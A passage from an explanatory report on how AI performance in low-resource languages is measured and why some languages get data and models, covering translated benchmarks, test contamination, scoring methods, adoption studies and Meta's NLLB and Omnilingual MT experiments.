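Xuan and colleagues object that this mixture makes it hard to tell a weak model from a weak translation. For MMLU-ProX they used the same method for every language. A Claude model translated the questions, OpenAI models checked them, and two professional translators in each of 15 languages rated a sample of 280 questions. Only the Yoruba law questions scored badly enough for the team to translate them again.

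Singh and colleagues compared models' scores on human and machine translations of the same questions in French, Korean and Yoruba. In French, models generally did better on the human version. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on the machine version. The researchers attribute this to models learning small languages largely from machine-translated web pages, so that a machine-translated test resembles their training data. Translationese, the unnatural wording that translation leaves in a text, would then make a question easier for the model and harder for a Yoruba speaker. Another possible explanation is that Google's translation stays closer to the English wording, which models handle well.

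Under either explanation, machine-translated tests hide part of the gap in small languages, while outright translation mistakes exaggerate it. Nobody can tell which effect is larger in Hausa or Somali without a human translation to compare them with. The same uncertainty affects the scoreboard of Pomerenke and colleagues, who machine-translated MMLU into 61 more languages to fill holes in its coverage. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of Icelandic, advises against machine-translated tests unless people have checked and corrected them, and warns that tests written by a language model can be just as bad.

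### Questions about American life

Even a perfect translation keeps the subject matter of the original. Singh and colleagues asked 200 people to review 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, with at least three people judging each one. They marked 28% as depending on knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions tied to one region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Law and history questions were often specifically American, and one set of questions on morals was about moral standards in the United States.

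Surprisingly, models did better on these culture-bound questions than on the neutral ones. The large open-weight models averaged 66.8% on the culture-bound questions and 61.6% on the neutral ones, probably because most culture-bound questions came from the humanities, where models do better than in science and medicine. Compared with the ranking of the 14 models on all 2,850 questions, the ranking on culture-bound questions had an average of 5.7 changes per language, against 3.4 for the neutral questions. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because 2,058 of the 2,850 questions were neutral, so the neutral ranking was bound to resemble the overall one.

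The scores varied slightly more between languages on culture-bound questions, which suggests that such questions widen the measured gap a little. But they probably do more to hide the real gap. A model that can answer questions about American law in Yoruba gets full marks without being tested on Nigerian law. A translated American exam contains hardly any of the local facts that Romanou and colleagues found to be the leading models' weak point.

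Wu and colleagues checked whether benchmark scores agree with what users prefer. They ranked 30 models by their scores on eight benchmarks in five languages, and compared the results with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. In Chinese, the correlation with the users' ranking was 0.47 for translated MMLU, 0.49 for Global-MMLU, and 0.68 for CMMLU, a collection of real Chinese exam questions.

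They conclude that tests should come from the language itself. But ARC, a set of science questions translated into Chinese with Google Translate, reached 0.82, well above CMMLU. MGSM, also a translation, reached 0.86. A test's content seems to matter at least as much as whether it is translated, and the comparison with a native exam covers only Chinese, a high-resource language.

### Leaked questions

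Benchmarks are usually public, so web crawls pick them up. A model trained on the questions and answers can score well from memory. Researchers call this problem contamination, and translation makes it harder to detect.

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) gave four small models extra training on English practice questions mixed with varying amounts of the MMLU test translated into Arabic. They then tested the models on the original English questions.

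| Model | Without the Arabic test questions | With all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

All four models improved on the test in English after training on it in Arabic, and two standard detection methods, which look for signs of memorised English, mostly missed this contamination. The models were exposed to the test much more heavily than they would be in an accidental leak. The effect was also inconsistent on a reading test, where memory should help less because the passage already contains the answer.

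Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for real leaks of test questions in seven open-weight models. They wrote nine paraphrases of each question and checked whether a model did reliably better on the original wording. They found signs of contamination in 67.9% of model and language combinations for PAWS-X, a test from 2019, and 45.5% for MGSM, from 2022. The figure for Global-MMLU was 1.7%, below the roughly 5% expected by chance. Old and famous tests therefore look unreliable and newer ones mostly clean, at least for these models, which did not include any of the leading commercial ones.

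Contamination could move the measured gap either way. Leaked English questions raise the English score most and exaggerate the gap, while a leaked Swahili translation conceals it. In a second experiment, models had to pick the original question from five options, the other four being slightly altered versions, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On MGSM they succeeded 44.0% of the time in English and 29.6% in other languages, which suggests that the English questions leaked more.

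But the quiz works badly in small languages. GPT-4.1 wrote the altered versions, and in Amharic some differed so little from the originals that no model could have told them apart. Another weakness is that a model's success rate on identical questions changed by as much as 23 points when the researchers presented them under a different benchmark's name.

Burkert and colleagues avoid leaks by keeping their questions private and publishing only scores and a few examples. But this means outsiders cannot search the questions for mistakes, the way Peter and colleagues searched MGSM.

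### Scoring text in a small language

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a translation or summary has to be judged for quality. The traditional method counts the words and short runs of words that the model's text shares with one a person wrote. BLEU, the best-known score of this kind, suits English better than Turkish. If a model writes "from the houses" instead of "from our houses", two of the three words match. In Turkish each phrase is a single word, so the same mistake, writing *evlerden* instead of *evlerimizden*, leaves no matching words.

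Word-matching therefore exaggerates the gap for languages that pack a lot into each word, and for languages without settled spelling, where a good answer may be spelled differently from the reference. Pomerenke and colleagues use a variant of BLEU that first splits the text with a tokeniser trained equally on all the languages in their translation test. They also report translation out of a language separately from translation into it. Scores for translation out of Hausa and out of Telugu are easier to compare when the target languages are the same, because the method is then scoring the same kind of text.

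Many researchers now ask a language model to grade the text instead. This removes the need for a human reference, but the judge should know the language at least as well as the model it grades, and in small languages it often doesn't. Judges also tend to give their own output higher scores, as Burkert and colleagues note. In their grammar test, models more often accepted faulty sentences than rejected correct ones. This suggests that AI judges score bad Fijian too high, and so probably hide part of the gap. The test used unusually difficult sentences, though, and judges may behave differently on ordinary text.

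Burkert and colleagues therefore judge translations by translating them back into English. Critics point out that a good final English text doesn't guarantee a good Fijian translation, although an earlier study found that human ratings of the two usually correlate. A simpler method is to test only translation and use the result to estimate performance on other tasks. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) finds that translation scores correlate with scores on many other benchmarks, but less closely with those on MGSM and INCLUDE's exam questions. It recommends using translation scores as a first check across many languages, before proper tests in the priority ones.

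### What developers report

Developers publish results for few languages. Anthropic reports Global-MMLU scores in 14 of the test's 41 languages other than English. The 14 are exactly those with professional translations or corrections. Limiting the results to these languages makes the published scores more trustworthy, but it leaves out Amharic, Hausa and Telugu, where a gap is more likely. Anthropic says Claude is capable in many more languages and advises customers to test the ones they need.

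OpenAI used its professional translations of MMLU to test its o1 models in 14 languages, and it reported 13 languages for GPT-5.

Uppadhyay and colleagues examined the documentation of 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. For 35% of them, the developer reported no multilingual test, and only four releases included multilingual safety results. None of the eight closed models came with a breakdown of its training text by language. The most popular multilingual tests, such as MGSM, each appeared in only four of the 23 reports. IrokoBench, which covers African languages, and MILU, a collection of Indian exams, hardly appeared. The audit may be too harsh in places, since it lists GPT among the models with sparse evidence despite OpenAI's published tables. But it shows that large developers don't necessarily report results on African or Indian language tests, even when good ones exist.

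### Does a test lead developers to improve a language?

Developers compare versions of a model by their test scores, so a change that harms an untested language goes unnoticed. Harmful choices in cleaning training text go unnoticed for the same reason. Penedo and colleagues had to clean the text for most of the languages in FineWeb2 without a usable test, and nobody can measure whether this made the text worse, or by how much, until such tests exist.

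Wu and colleagues argue that weak results in small languages drive researchers towards larger ones, which widens the gap, but they do not test this. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) makes the related argument that leaderboards gave researchers strong reasons to raise scores, often at the expense of understanding how people use a language. If so, evaluations do influence where researchers put their effort, but some of that effort goes into doing well on the tests rather than into the language itself.

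Yoruba is a useful example. After OpenAI published its professional translation, Anthropic used it to report Claude's performance. Successive versions of Anthropic's page give each model's Yoruba score as a percentage of its English score.

| Version of the page | Yoruba, best model | Yoruba, worst model | Swahili, best model | Swahili, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 78.9 | 46.1 | 89.5 | 64.7 |
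| June 2026 | 80.3 | 52.7 | 91.1 | 78.3 |
| Late 2026 | 98.5 | 87.0 | 99.2 | 94.0 |

The comparison is rough, because Anthropic has since switched to Global-MMLU and the models now run at their highest effort. But the questions should be much the same, since Global-MMLU took its Yoruba and Swahili versions from OpenAI. We would expect this pattern if developers worked on the languages in their tables, but also if the models had improved in every language. Telling these apart would require scores over the same period for a similar language that the table omits, such as Igbo.

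Other evidence suggests that models can improve in a language without a public test for it. GPT-4o did far better than GPT-4 on science questions translated into Northern Sotho. OpenAI and its partners developed those questions to assess GPT-4o, so their publication can't have prompted the improvement, though OpenAI may have had private tests. Burkert and colleagues also found rapid recent progress in translating low-resource languages, which most benchmarks omit or fold into an average. Developers did have some way to measure this progress, because a collection called FLORES-200 has the same sentences in 200 languages.

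Some of this evidence fits a different view, that people mostly build tests for languages they already care about, and that the tests do not create that interest. MMLU-ProX cost about $80,000 for 29 languages, or less than $3,000 each. A large company that wanted to know how its model performs in Amharic could easily pay for a test, and OpenAI did pay for one in Yoruba. On this view, interest in a language would bring more data and tuning, and so better models, with or without a test. The correlation that Massoud and Ahmadi found between a language's benchmarks and its translation quality fits either view.

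Some communities that lack a large company's money hope that a test will attract it. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) sets out plans for a test of 600 English items with translations into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of Namibia. Its developers expect it to put pressure on companies whose choice of languages is otherwise hard to question, though it has not yet done so. The plan could allow a fairer trial of whether tests speed up progress than Yoruba does, because neighbouring languages such as Otjiherero also lack tests and will still lack them at first. If models then improved faster in Oshindonga than in Otjiherero, on questions that no developer had seen, the test would be a likely cause.

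## Why do some languages get data and research while others do not?

Languages that lack text mostly lack research papers and tests too, so these shortages probably share causes. Commonly proposed causes are the number of speakers, their wealth, state support, colonial history, internet access and what companies stand to earn. Researchers can't vary these in an experiment, so they compare languages or countries and try to separate factors that tend to occur together.

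### Models for 6,003 languages

The widest comparison is *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026). It counts the models and datasets that developers posted for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. It tracks changes by using archived copies of the site from December of each year from 2020 to 2025.

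The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where every language has the same number of models, to 1, where a single language has them all. The coefficient was 0.91, roughly what would result if 9% of the languages shared all the models equally and the rest had none. Many models list dozens or hundreds of languages, and counting only models for a single language raised the coefficient to 0.97.

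The team also ranked the languages by number of models. Each time the rank doubles, the number falls by nearly half down to about rank 116, and by more than two-thirds after that. Almost all the languages above that rank are official languages of a state or an international body, with schools, offices and publishers that use them.

Having more speakers helps, but only modestly. Among the 1,732 languages with at least one model, the relation is roughly

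models = constant × speakers^0.312

A language with ten times as many speakers as another has about twice as many models, and one with a thousand times as many speakers has about nine times as many. The number of speakers accounts for about 30% of the variation in the number of models, with both counts on a logarithmic scale. The calculation leaves out languages with no models. Most of those probably have few speakers, so including them would make the number of speakers look more important.

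Some languages have many more or fewer models than their number of speakers would suggest. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models, and Chittagonian, a language of Bangladesh with 13 million speakers, has one. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, which has 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria. Single cases like these are weak evidence, because a few uploads can change such small counts considerably. Nigerian Pidgin only just qualified as an outlier, and about one language in twenty would fall that far below the trend by chance. The geographical pattern is better evidence. The large languages with unusually few models are mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East, while those with unusually many for their size are overwhelmingly European.

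Besides usefulness to speakers, clean text, academic tradition and developers' enthusiasm all seem to attract work on a language. Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English have more models than their lack of native speakers would predict, and so do the invented languages Esperanto and Interlingua. Microsoft added Klingon, from the television series *Star Trek*, to its translator in 2013, when Somali, Cantonese and Igbo had no machine translation.

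A model's presence on Hugging Face shows that somebody made an effort, but it doesn't show that the model works. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* cites Meta's claim of speech recognition for 1,600 languages and argues that such figures have not meant reliable service in local communities. A count of the models on Hugging Face also misses closed commercial models such as Claude, because companies don't post them there.

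Occhini and colleagues claim that the divide between languages is widening exponentially. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages at the bottom, such as Kwangali in Namibia, gained about four, so the gap in the number of models is certainly growing. But the accuracy gap in the strongest commercial models has narrowed sharply over the same years, at least in the languages that developers test, and one more English model adds little to what English speakers already have.

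### Text, wealth and Bibles

To explain the differences, the team collected figures on each language's text, its speakers and the places where it is native. They looked for the combination that best predicted the number of models for each language, controlling for language family, country and region. Four predictors were statistically significant: whether the language has a Bible translation, its number of speakers, and the amount of material it has in each of two collections, one of translated text and one of speech. Having a Bible translation was the strongest predictor, and no measure of wealth or internet access was among the four.

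A Bible is often the longest text in a small language, and its numbered verses match those in other languages, so developers can use it as translation data. The cleaning of FineWeb2 showed that language identifiers are also trained on Bibles for many small languages. Text in a language without a Bible is therefore hard to find on the web. Missionary work may still influence which languages have software. But Bible translators tend to choose languages with a settled community of potential readers, and those communities might have attracted developers anyway.

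Wealth and internet access mattered in a second analysis, in which the team condensed the figures into two scores. The first mainly covered text and existing AI resources, and the second mainly covered internet use, education and human development. Each score independently predicted the number of models. The effects were about the same size (0.229 and 0.215), though the estimate for the second score was three times as uncertain.

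The text score includes the number of datasets on Hugging Face, and people who post a model for a language often post its dataset too, so we should expect the score to predict the number of models. The social score has a different fault, because it uses regional or national averages. An Aboriginal language in Queensland gets Queensland's figure for education and Australia's for internet use, which probably make its speakers' circumstances look better than they are.

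A country's wealth alone doesn't ensure that models cover its minority languages. In Nigeria, 14.7% of languages are covered by at least one model, compared with 14% in the United States and 6.8% in Australia.

Occhini and colleagues turned their data into an index called EQUATE, which rates how ready each language is for AI development. It combines scores for AI resources, digital infrastructure, and social and economic conditions. The index multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, then lowers the result if the language lacks certain yes-or-no features. A high score in one area therefore can't fully make up for a low score in another. A language scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, where an ordinary average would give 0.63.

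By this measure, 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, have the foundations for more language technology but have fewer than three models or other technologies. If that is right, a lack of text or infrastructure can't fully explain their neglect. However, the weights come from a survey of experts, most of them at universities in Europe and North America, and a different panel might produce a different list.

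### Can state support outweigh the market?

Several languages in Finland have far more models than their numbers of speakers would predict, including Finnish, North Sámi, and Inari Sámi. Inari Sámi has only a few hundred speakers, too few for any company to expect to earn much from them. Occhini and colleagues attribute the high number of models to the European Union's support for minority languages.

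Finland is also a rich country, so the case of the Sámi languages alone doesn't separate the effect of policy from that of wealth. But the United States and Australia are rich too, and most of their Indigenous languages have no models. Something besides national income must therefore have helped the Sámi languages, most likely public institutions. Basque and Welsh, which also have far more resources than their numbers of speakers would suggest, fit this explanation.

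Official status can't explain why Breton has models, because French is the only official language of France. Universities, volunteers and the resources of a wealthy region are more likely reasons. Attention doesn't guarantee quality, since Breton had the highest error rate when Joshi and colleagues compared a 2019 system's results in five languages.

Colonial history affects which languages get data partly through the state. Many African governments kept English, French or Portuguese for schools, courts and offices after independence, so public money still funds text in those languages. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* compares AI in foreign languages to colonisation because such AI pushes speakers towards languages such as English, French and Spanish. The statistical analysis behind EQUATE has no direct measure of colonial history, so the evidence for its influence is indirect.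 The steeper fall in the number of models among languages without official status is consistent with that influence.

Governments can have reasons to act that companies lack. About 10% of Indians speak English, according to Tech Policy Press, so a government that offered digital services only in English would not reach most of its citizens. India's state-backed Bhashini project already supplies translation and voice software to several government services. Nigeria's government announced in 2024 that it would train a model on five low-resource languages and accented English, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). Charities also provide some money. Cheney (2025) reports that the Gates Foundation and other donors pledged $10 million to include African languages in AI models.

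### The feedback loop

Some researchers argue that neglect sustains itself. When software works badly in a language, its speakers tend to write in English or a national language instead. Little new text in their own language then appears online, so the next generation of software has too little to learn from and also works badly.

*Versteasch du mi?* (2026), a study of AI and non-standard language, describes a similar loop among developers of software for Kurdish. A lack of open datasets discourages investment, and without investment nobody creates datasets to share. Most speakers of Southern Kurdish under 50 know Persian or Arabic well, so some may give up using Kurdish online.

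A shortage of text makes models worse, as the experiments on training text show, but it is much less clear that bad chatbots in turn lead people to write less online. Conversations with a chatbot don't appear on the public web, and people write to friends and post on social media with or without one. The differences in the amount of text are also older than chatbots. FineWeb2, which has far more text in Vietnamese than in Telugu, draws mostly on web crawls from before ChatGPT existed. Poor chatbots can't have caused that gap, though earlier tools such as keyboards, spelling checkers and search engines may have contributed.

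### Do people use AI less where it knows their language badly?

Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tested the first link more directly in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, which compared 147 countries and territories. They measured use by Microsoft's estimate of the share of working-age people who use AI. They sorted languages into three groups by the amount of web text and had GPT-5 identify each country's dominant language from the CIA's *World Factbook*. A country counted as low-resource if its dominant language was in the group with the least text.

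In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people in the low-resource countries used AI, against 21.3% elsewhere. The low-resource countries are also poorer, so the team adjusted for income per head, access to electricity, internet access and population age. They gave extra weight to the other countries that most resembled the low-resource ones on these measures, then estimated how many people in the low-resource countries would use AI if only the language category changed.

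| | Share of working-age people using AI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Low-resource countries, actual | 10.0% |
| Low-resource countries, estimate with a better-supplied language | 12.1% |
| Plausible range for that estimate | 10.4% to 13.8% |

The shortfall of 2.1 points is about a fifth of actual use, hence the claim that these countries have 20% fewer users than expected. But it is less than a fifth of the raw gap of 11.4 points, so even at face value, the result implies that language is a smaller barrier than income, electricity, internet access and age combined.

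The estimate is fragile. After weighting, the comparison group had an effective size of only about 21 countries. Three other statistical methods gave shortfalls of 1.7 to 2.3 points, but the uncertainty range just included zero for two of them. The estimate for 2024 was 1.2 points, and its range also included zero. The team found no clear change in the shortfall between the two years.

Sorting countries by one dominant language is also crude. Nigeria, Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource, presumably because of English, Portuguese and French. Indonesia counts as low-resource, although the paper lists Indonesian as mid-resource. Paraguay counts as high-resource, although many Paraguayans speak Guarani, one of the paper's examples of a low-resource language. Such errors usually make a real difference look smaller, so the shortfall may be larger than it appears.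 Misra and colleagues report that other ways of sorting countries gave similar or larger shortfalls.

Omitted factors are a more serious problem. The adjustment doesn't include literacy, digital skills or the price of AI services, which could produce a shortfall that has nothing to do with language. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share of people with basic digital skills at 70% in the Global North and 48% in the Global South. Price probably matters too. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that use of DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and attributes this to its price and to promotion with partners such as Huawei.

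The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the estimates of use come largely from Windows users, with adjustments for computer ownership and mobile use. Any error in those adjustments would matter most where people go online mainly by phone.

The paper concludes that the only solution is to build better training data for low-resource languages. The regression doesn't support this conclusion because it can't show why people in these countries use AI less, or whether more text would lead them to use it more.

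### Which language do people choose?

Conversation data can show what language people use with a chatbot, while country averages can't. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally lower than the share of the population who know English, while in Asia and Africa it was higher.

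They then compared how often people used each language with how well fifteen models scored in it on MMLU-ProX. Languages with scores below about 65 were generally used less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that, use rose with the score. Models averaged 41 in African languages, which were almost absent from the conversations.

The loop would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. The sample includes only people who had at least five conversations, and these early users may be better educated and know more English than their neighbours. Schoolwork was the most common purpose in two-thirds of the countries and especially common in poorer ones. Many African secondary schools teach in English, so a pupil asking for help with English homework would write in English even if the chatbot's Hausa were excellent. Daepp and Slaughter make no claim about cause. They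 suggest that a better test would be whether people start using a language more after a new model improves in it.

South Korea comes closest to such a test. On a Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. The share of working-age Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026. But during the same period the government passed a new AI law and expanded its own use of AI, and a craze for ChatGPT pictures in the style of Japan's Studio Ghibli brought in millions of new users. Microsoft lists the better models, the government's actions and the craze as causes, but can't say how much each contributed. Korean also has plenty of text, so the same may not be true of Hausa.

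Microsoft also attributes rapid growth in use across much of Asia to better model performance in local languages. Its evidence is rising scores in 14 languages, including Korean and Japanese but not Thai, Mongolian, Persian, Lao or Turkish. Thailand, Mongolia, Iran, Laos and Turkey were all among the seven countries where use grew fastest. Models may well have improved in those languages too, but Microsoft's scores don't cover them.

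Good service in the national language isn't enough to make people use AI. English is the best-served language, yet the United States ranked 21st in AI use in early 2026, with 31.3% of working-age people using it, against 47.8% in France. Better service in smaller languages has not yet closed the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries, which was still widening in the second quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft figures reported by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

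### Choice, demand and consent

Many people who speak a low-resource language also read and write a larger one, and may prefer the larger one for the things they would ask a chatbot. This is the case for several languages with surprisingly few models. Wu Chinese has about 80 million speakers and 10 models, but its speakers normally write standard Chinese. Speakers of Chittagonian mostly write Bengali. On this view, these languages have few models because their speakers use different languages for different purposes, much as Bird argues, and not because of neglect.

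That is probably right for some languages, but the language people use now is a poor guide to the one they would prefer. Someone who writes to a chatbot in English because its Igbo is bad looks the same as someone who prefers English. About nine in ten people in India don't speak English, so many can't switch to it, though some can use a large Indian language such as Hindi.

Companies can fairly say that they follow demand. OpenAI opened an office in Seoul after South Korea became its second-largest market for paid ChatGPT subscriptions. A language whose speakers are poor offers less revenue, and it can also cost more to serve. The United Nations Development Programme's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* says that using AI in less-served languages can cost up to five times as much as in English. A World Bank blog post notes that Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant supported no native African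 language, although Africa has more than 2,000. Market size would explain that better than any technical obstacle, at least for languages with as many speakers as Hausa.

But demand depends partly on what companies have already built. Few people will pay for a product that fails in their language, so a company can learn little from low sales there about how many people would buy a good one. Demand also matters less for chatbots than it did for older products. A voice assistant needed separate work for each language, while a large model learns many languages from its training data whether or not anyone plans to sell to their speakers. This helps explain why the strongest models improved so much in Yoruba without a rich Yoruba-speaking market. Occhini and colleagues warn that if funders decide the large companies' multilingual products are good enough, they may stop paying for projects that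 speakers run themselves.

Some communities may not want outsiders to collect their language. EQUATE rates whether development is feasible, and its creators stress that even when the score is high, only speakers can say whether they want it. Another article in Tech Policy Press argues that adding data to a training set is not the same as including a community. UNDP's *Harnessing Multilingual AI for Industrial Development Growth and Powering Local Communities* recommends that communities write their own licences to decide who may use their recordings and texts.

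Refusal to share data can't explain why languages with tens of millions of speakers have so few resources, because no single body could refuse on behalf of all Hausa or Bengali speakers. It may explain some of the lowest resource counts, but nobody records refusals, so a language whose speakers refused looks the same in the data as one whose speakers were never asked. A licence protects only the data a community still controls, and web crawlers generally collect public pages without asking, so text already online may end up in a corpus whatever its speakers want.

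## What happens when a neglected language is given more resources?

When a company or community invests in a neglected language, the result also tests explanations of why systems worked badly in it. Most projects change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered, but some have also trained a system without the added resource for comparison.

### From 200 languages to 1,600

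In 2022 Meta released No Language Left Behind (NLLB), a translator for 200 languages, many of which had almost no translated text except the Bible. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways the team created more training data. Software searched web text for sentences that seemed to mean the same thing in two languages, and found 1.1 billion new pairs covering 148 languages. The team also used back-translation, in which a program translates real text in a small language, such as Wolof, into English. The translator then trains in the opposite direction, with the machine-made English as input and the real Wolof as the answer.

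Together these raised chrF++ scores for translation into English from the languages with the fewest resources by 12.5 points. The chrF++ scale runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one in words and short runs of letters.

The team also changed the training method while keeping the data the same. Models tend to memorise the few examples they have in a small language, so the team randomly switched off parts of the model and waited until late in training to add the languages most prone to memorisation. The languages with the least data gained 3.9 points when translated into English, and high-resource languages lost 2.6. The way languages share a model therefore matters, but new text seems to have mattered about three times as much, though this comparison is rough because the two gains come from separate experiments.

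NLLB scored 44% higher than the best earlier systems on BLEU, a word-matching score. Human judges rated 55 of its roughly 40,000 translation directions and gave them an average score of 4.26 out of 5.

Meta's successor appeared in March 2026 and covers 1,600 languages. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, started from Meta's Llama 3, enlarged its vocabulary to 256,000 tokens, continued its pretraining on text in about 2,000 languages and then tuned it to translate. They tested it on BOUQuET, a set of passages that linguists wrote to test translation and translators have put into 275 languages. The table uses chrF++ to compare the new 8-billion-parameter model with Llama 3 at the same size, and groups languages by how many sentences they have with a human translation.

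| Translated sentences available | Into the language: Llama 3 | Into the language: Omnilingual | Into English: Llama 3 | Into English: Omnilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 million | 52.7 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 65.1 |
| 1 to 50 million | 26.0 | 45.8 | 39.8 | 53.5 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 13.1 | 30.8 | 27.5 | 38.7 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 9.5 | 18.8 | 21.6 | 27.6 |
| Fewer than 1,000 | 8.2 | 12.6 | 20.6 | 21.6 |

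Gains were largest in the second and third rows, where there was a fair amount of text that Llama 3 had made little use of, and smallest in the last row, where there was hardly any text to add. We would expect this pattern if the added text were the main cause. But even the best-supplied languages gained 8 points, probably because the new model had specialised in translation, which must also explain some of the other gains. The larger vocabulary could have helped too, although fairer tokenisers on their own have made little difference to the quality of answers.

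### Learning a language from the Bible

For most of the 1,600 languages, the translated text is essentially one Bible. Of the 1,561 language varieties in the project's widest test, 1,289 have between 1,000 and 40,000 translated sentences. The team trained on other books of the Bible and tested on the Gospel of John, but about 30% of John's verses closely resemble verses elsewhere in the Bible. Alastruey and colleagues accept that the subject matter is narrow, and warn that a model trained to write in this style would sound very unnatural.

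Even on this favourable test, the results are mixed. The team estimated that the new model could convey the main meaning of most sentences when translating into English from 440 languages, up from 221 for NLLB four years earlier. Both models met a stricter standard, which the team calls "good", for only about 130 languages.

Writing in these languages is even harder. The new model's output was better than chance in about 1,200 languages, compared with 300 to 400 for other systems. But output that is better than chance can still be useless, and automatic scores can't measure whether a sentence in a very small language sounds natural.

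The team also asked people to judge translations in 57 directions on a five-point scale. The new model averaged 3.38 and the strongest rival 2.67. For translations from well-supplied into poorly supplied languages, the averages were 2.99 and 1.61, so human judges also found an improvement. In three directions, though, both systems mostly got the lowest possible score. One was from Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico, and another was from Hausa into Kanuri.

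The judges also caught errors that the automatic scores did not adequately reflect. One system translated the Swedish word for "cucumber" as "tomato", which the judges treated as a serious error but which barely lowered the automatic scores. Some translations into Egyptian Arabic came out in Modern Standard Arabic, and only the judges marked them down. The best automatic score correlated with human judgement at 0.62 for translation between well-supplied languages and 0.49 between poorly supplied ones, so reported gains are less trustworthy for poorly supplied languages.

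### Text that machines make

Back-translation is cheap, and Alastruey and colleagues tested it by training the same 3-billion-parameter model with and without it. For languages with the least text, it raised translation scores from 20.0 to 24.3 into the language and from 38.2 to 41.3 into English.

As the share of machine-made text in the training mixture rose to 20%, the score for translating these languages into English rose from 38.2 to 41.1, but at 75% it had fallen to 39.9. High-resource languages kept improving over the whole range. The difference is probably because the back-translation program makes more mistakes in small languages, and the extra text repeats them.

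This time, adding mined pairs barely raised the average score for translation into English, from 42.09 to 42.16, though Alastruey and colleagues count this as evidence that mining works. They mined only about 100,000 pairs in 60 languages, compared with NLLB's 1.1 billion, so the experiment is weak evidence about mining on a large scale.

Another approach is to train a cheaper model on a strong model's output. An early attempt, *From LLM to NMT* (2024), used Claude 3 Opus to translate 7,996 Yoruba sentences from BBC news articles into English, at a cost of $46. The researchers then trained a small version of NLLB further on these translations, and did the same with Google's translations of the same articles.

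| System | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Small NLLB model before | 22.82 | 43.23 |
| After training on Google's translations | 20.81 | 42.29 |
| After training on Claude's translations | 22.61 | 44.15 |
| Claude itself, translating whole articles | 26.17 | 47.06 |

The paper claims to improve on the best Yoruba–English translation, and its small model did score higher than Google Translate and the largest NLLB model on chrF++. But it gained less than a point on one measure over the model it started from, and lost slightly on the other. The BBC tests used only 100 sentences per language, so a difference that small could be due to chance. The training and test sentences were also both BBC news, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a conversation or a clinic leaflet. The clearest finding is that training on Google's translations made the model worse, so the quality of artificial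 text matters more than having some.

Vietnamese has far more text than Yoruba, but its language models can still fail in ways that scores may not show. In Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes Vietnamese models that were trained on machine translations and often failed because the phrasing was highly unnatural, even though the individual words made sense. Koyejo thinks translation is a good way to start but unlikely to solve the problem.

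### A few thousand good sentences

When bulk text is poor, a small amount of careful human translation might help more. For a collection called MeDLEy, linguists wrote about 2,200 sentences designed to cover 61 features of grammar, such as ways of marking politeness or location. Professionals translated them into 109 low-resource languages. Alastruey and colleagues used the collection to further train two existing models in Bambara, Mossi, Wolof, Yoruba and Ganda. The chrF++ scores are averages over the five languages.

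| Human translations added | Llama 3.1, into the languages | Llama 3.1, into English | NLLB, into the languages | NLLB, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 14.5 | 31.8 | 39.4 |
| MeDLEy | 22.3 | 23.2 | 30.6 | 43.4 |
| MeDLEy and two similar collections | 28.1 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 42.9 |

Llama 3.1 started with almost no ability in these languages, and a few thousand sentences more than doubled its score for writing them. NLLB had already been trained on far more text in them, and its score changed little. Even with all three collections, Llama still scored below the original NLLB. So the first good sentences help a lot, but they don't replace large amounts of ordinary text.

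Adding text late in training can also make translation worse. Alastruey and colleagues gave the Omnilingual model more training on human translations for 25 difficult languages. For the 20 hardest, the score for translation into the languages rose from 24.1 to 28.9, but the score for translation into English fell from 29.9 to 29.0. For the other five, the score for translation into English fell from 48.4 to 42.7. They suspect that the model saw the same English sentences too many times, because sources such as the Bible pair one English text with many languages.

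The same data helped when the team used it as reference material instead of training the model further on it. Software looked up human translations of similar sentences and showed them to the model before it translated. In the 20 hardest languages, this raised the score for translation into English from 29.9 to 36.2. The model could evidently use the information, so the earlier drop came from how the team had trained it, not from the text.

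### Recordings in place of text

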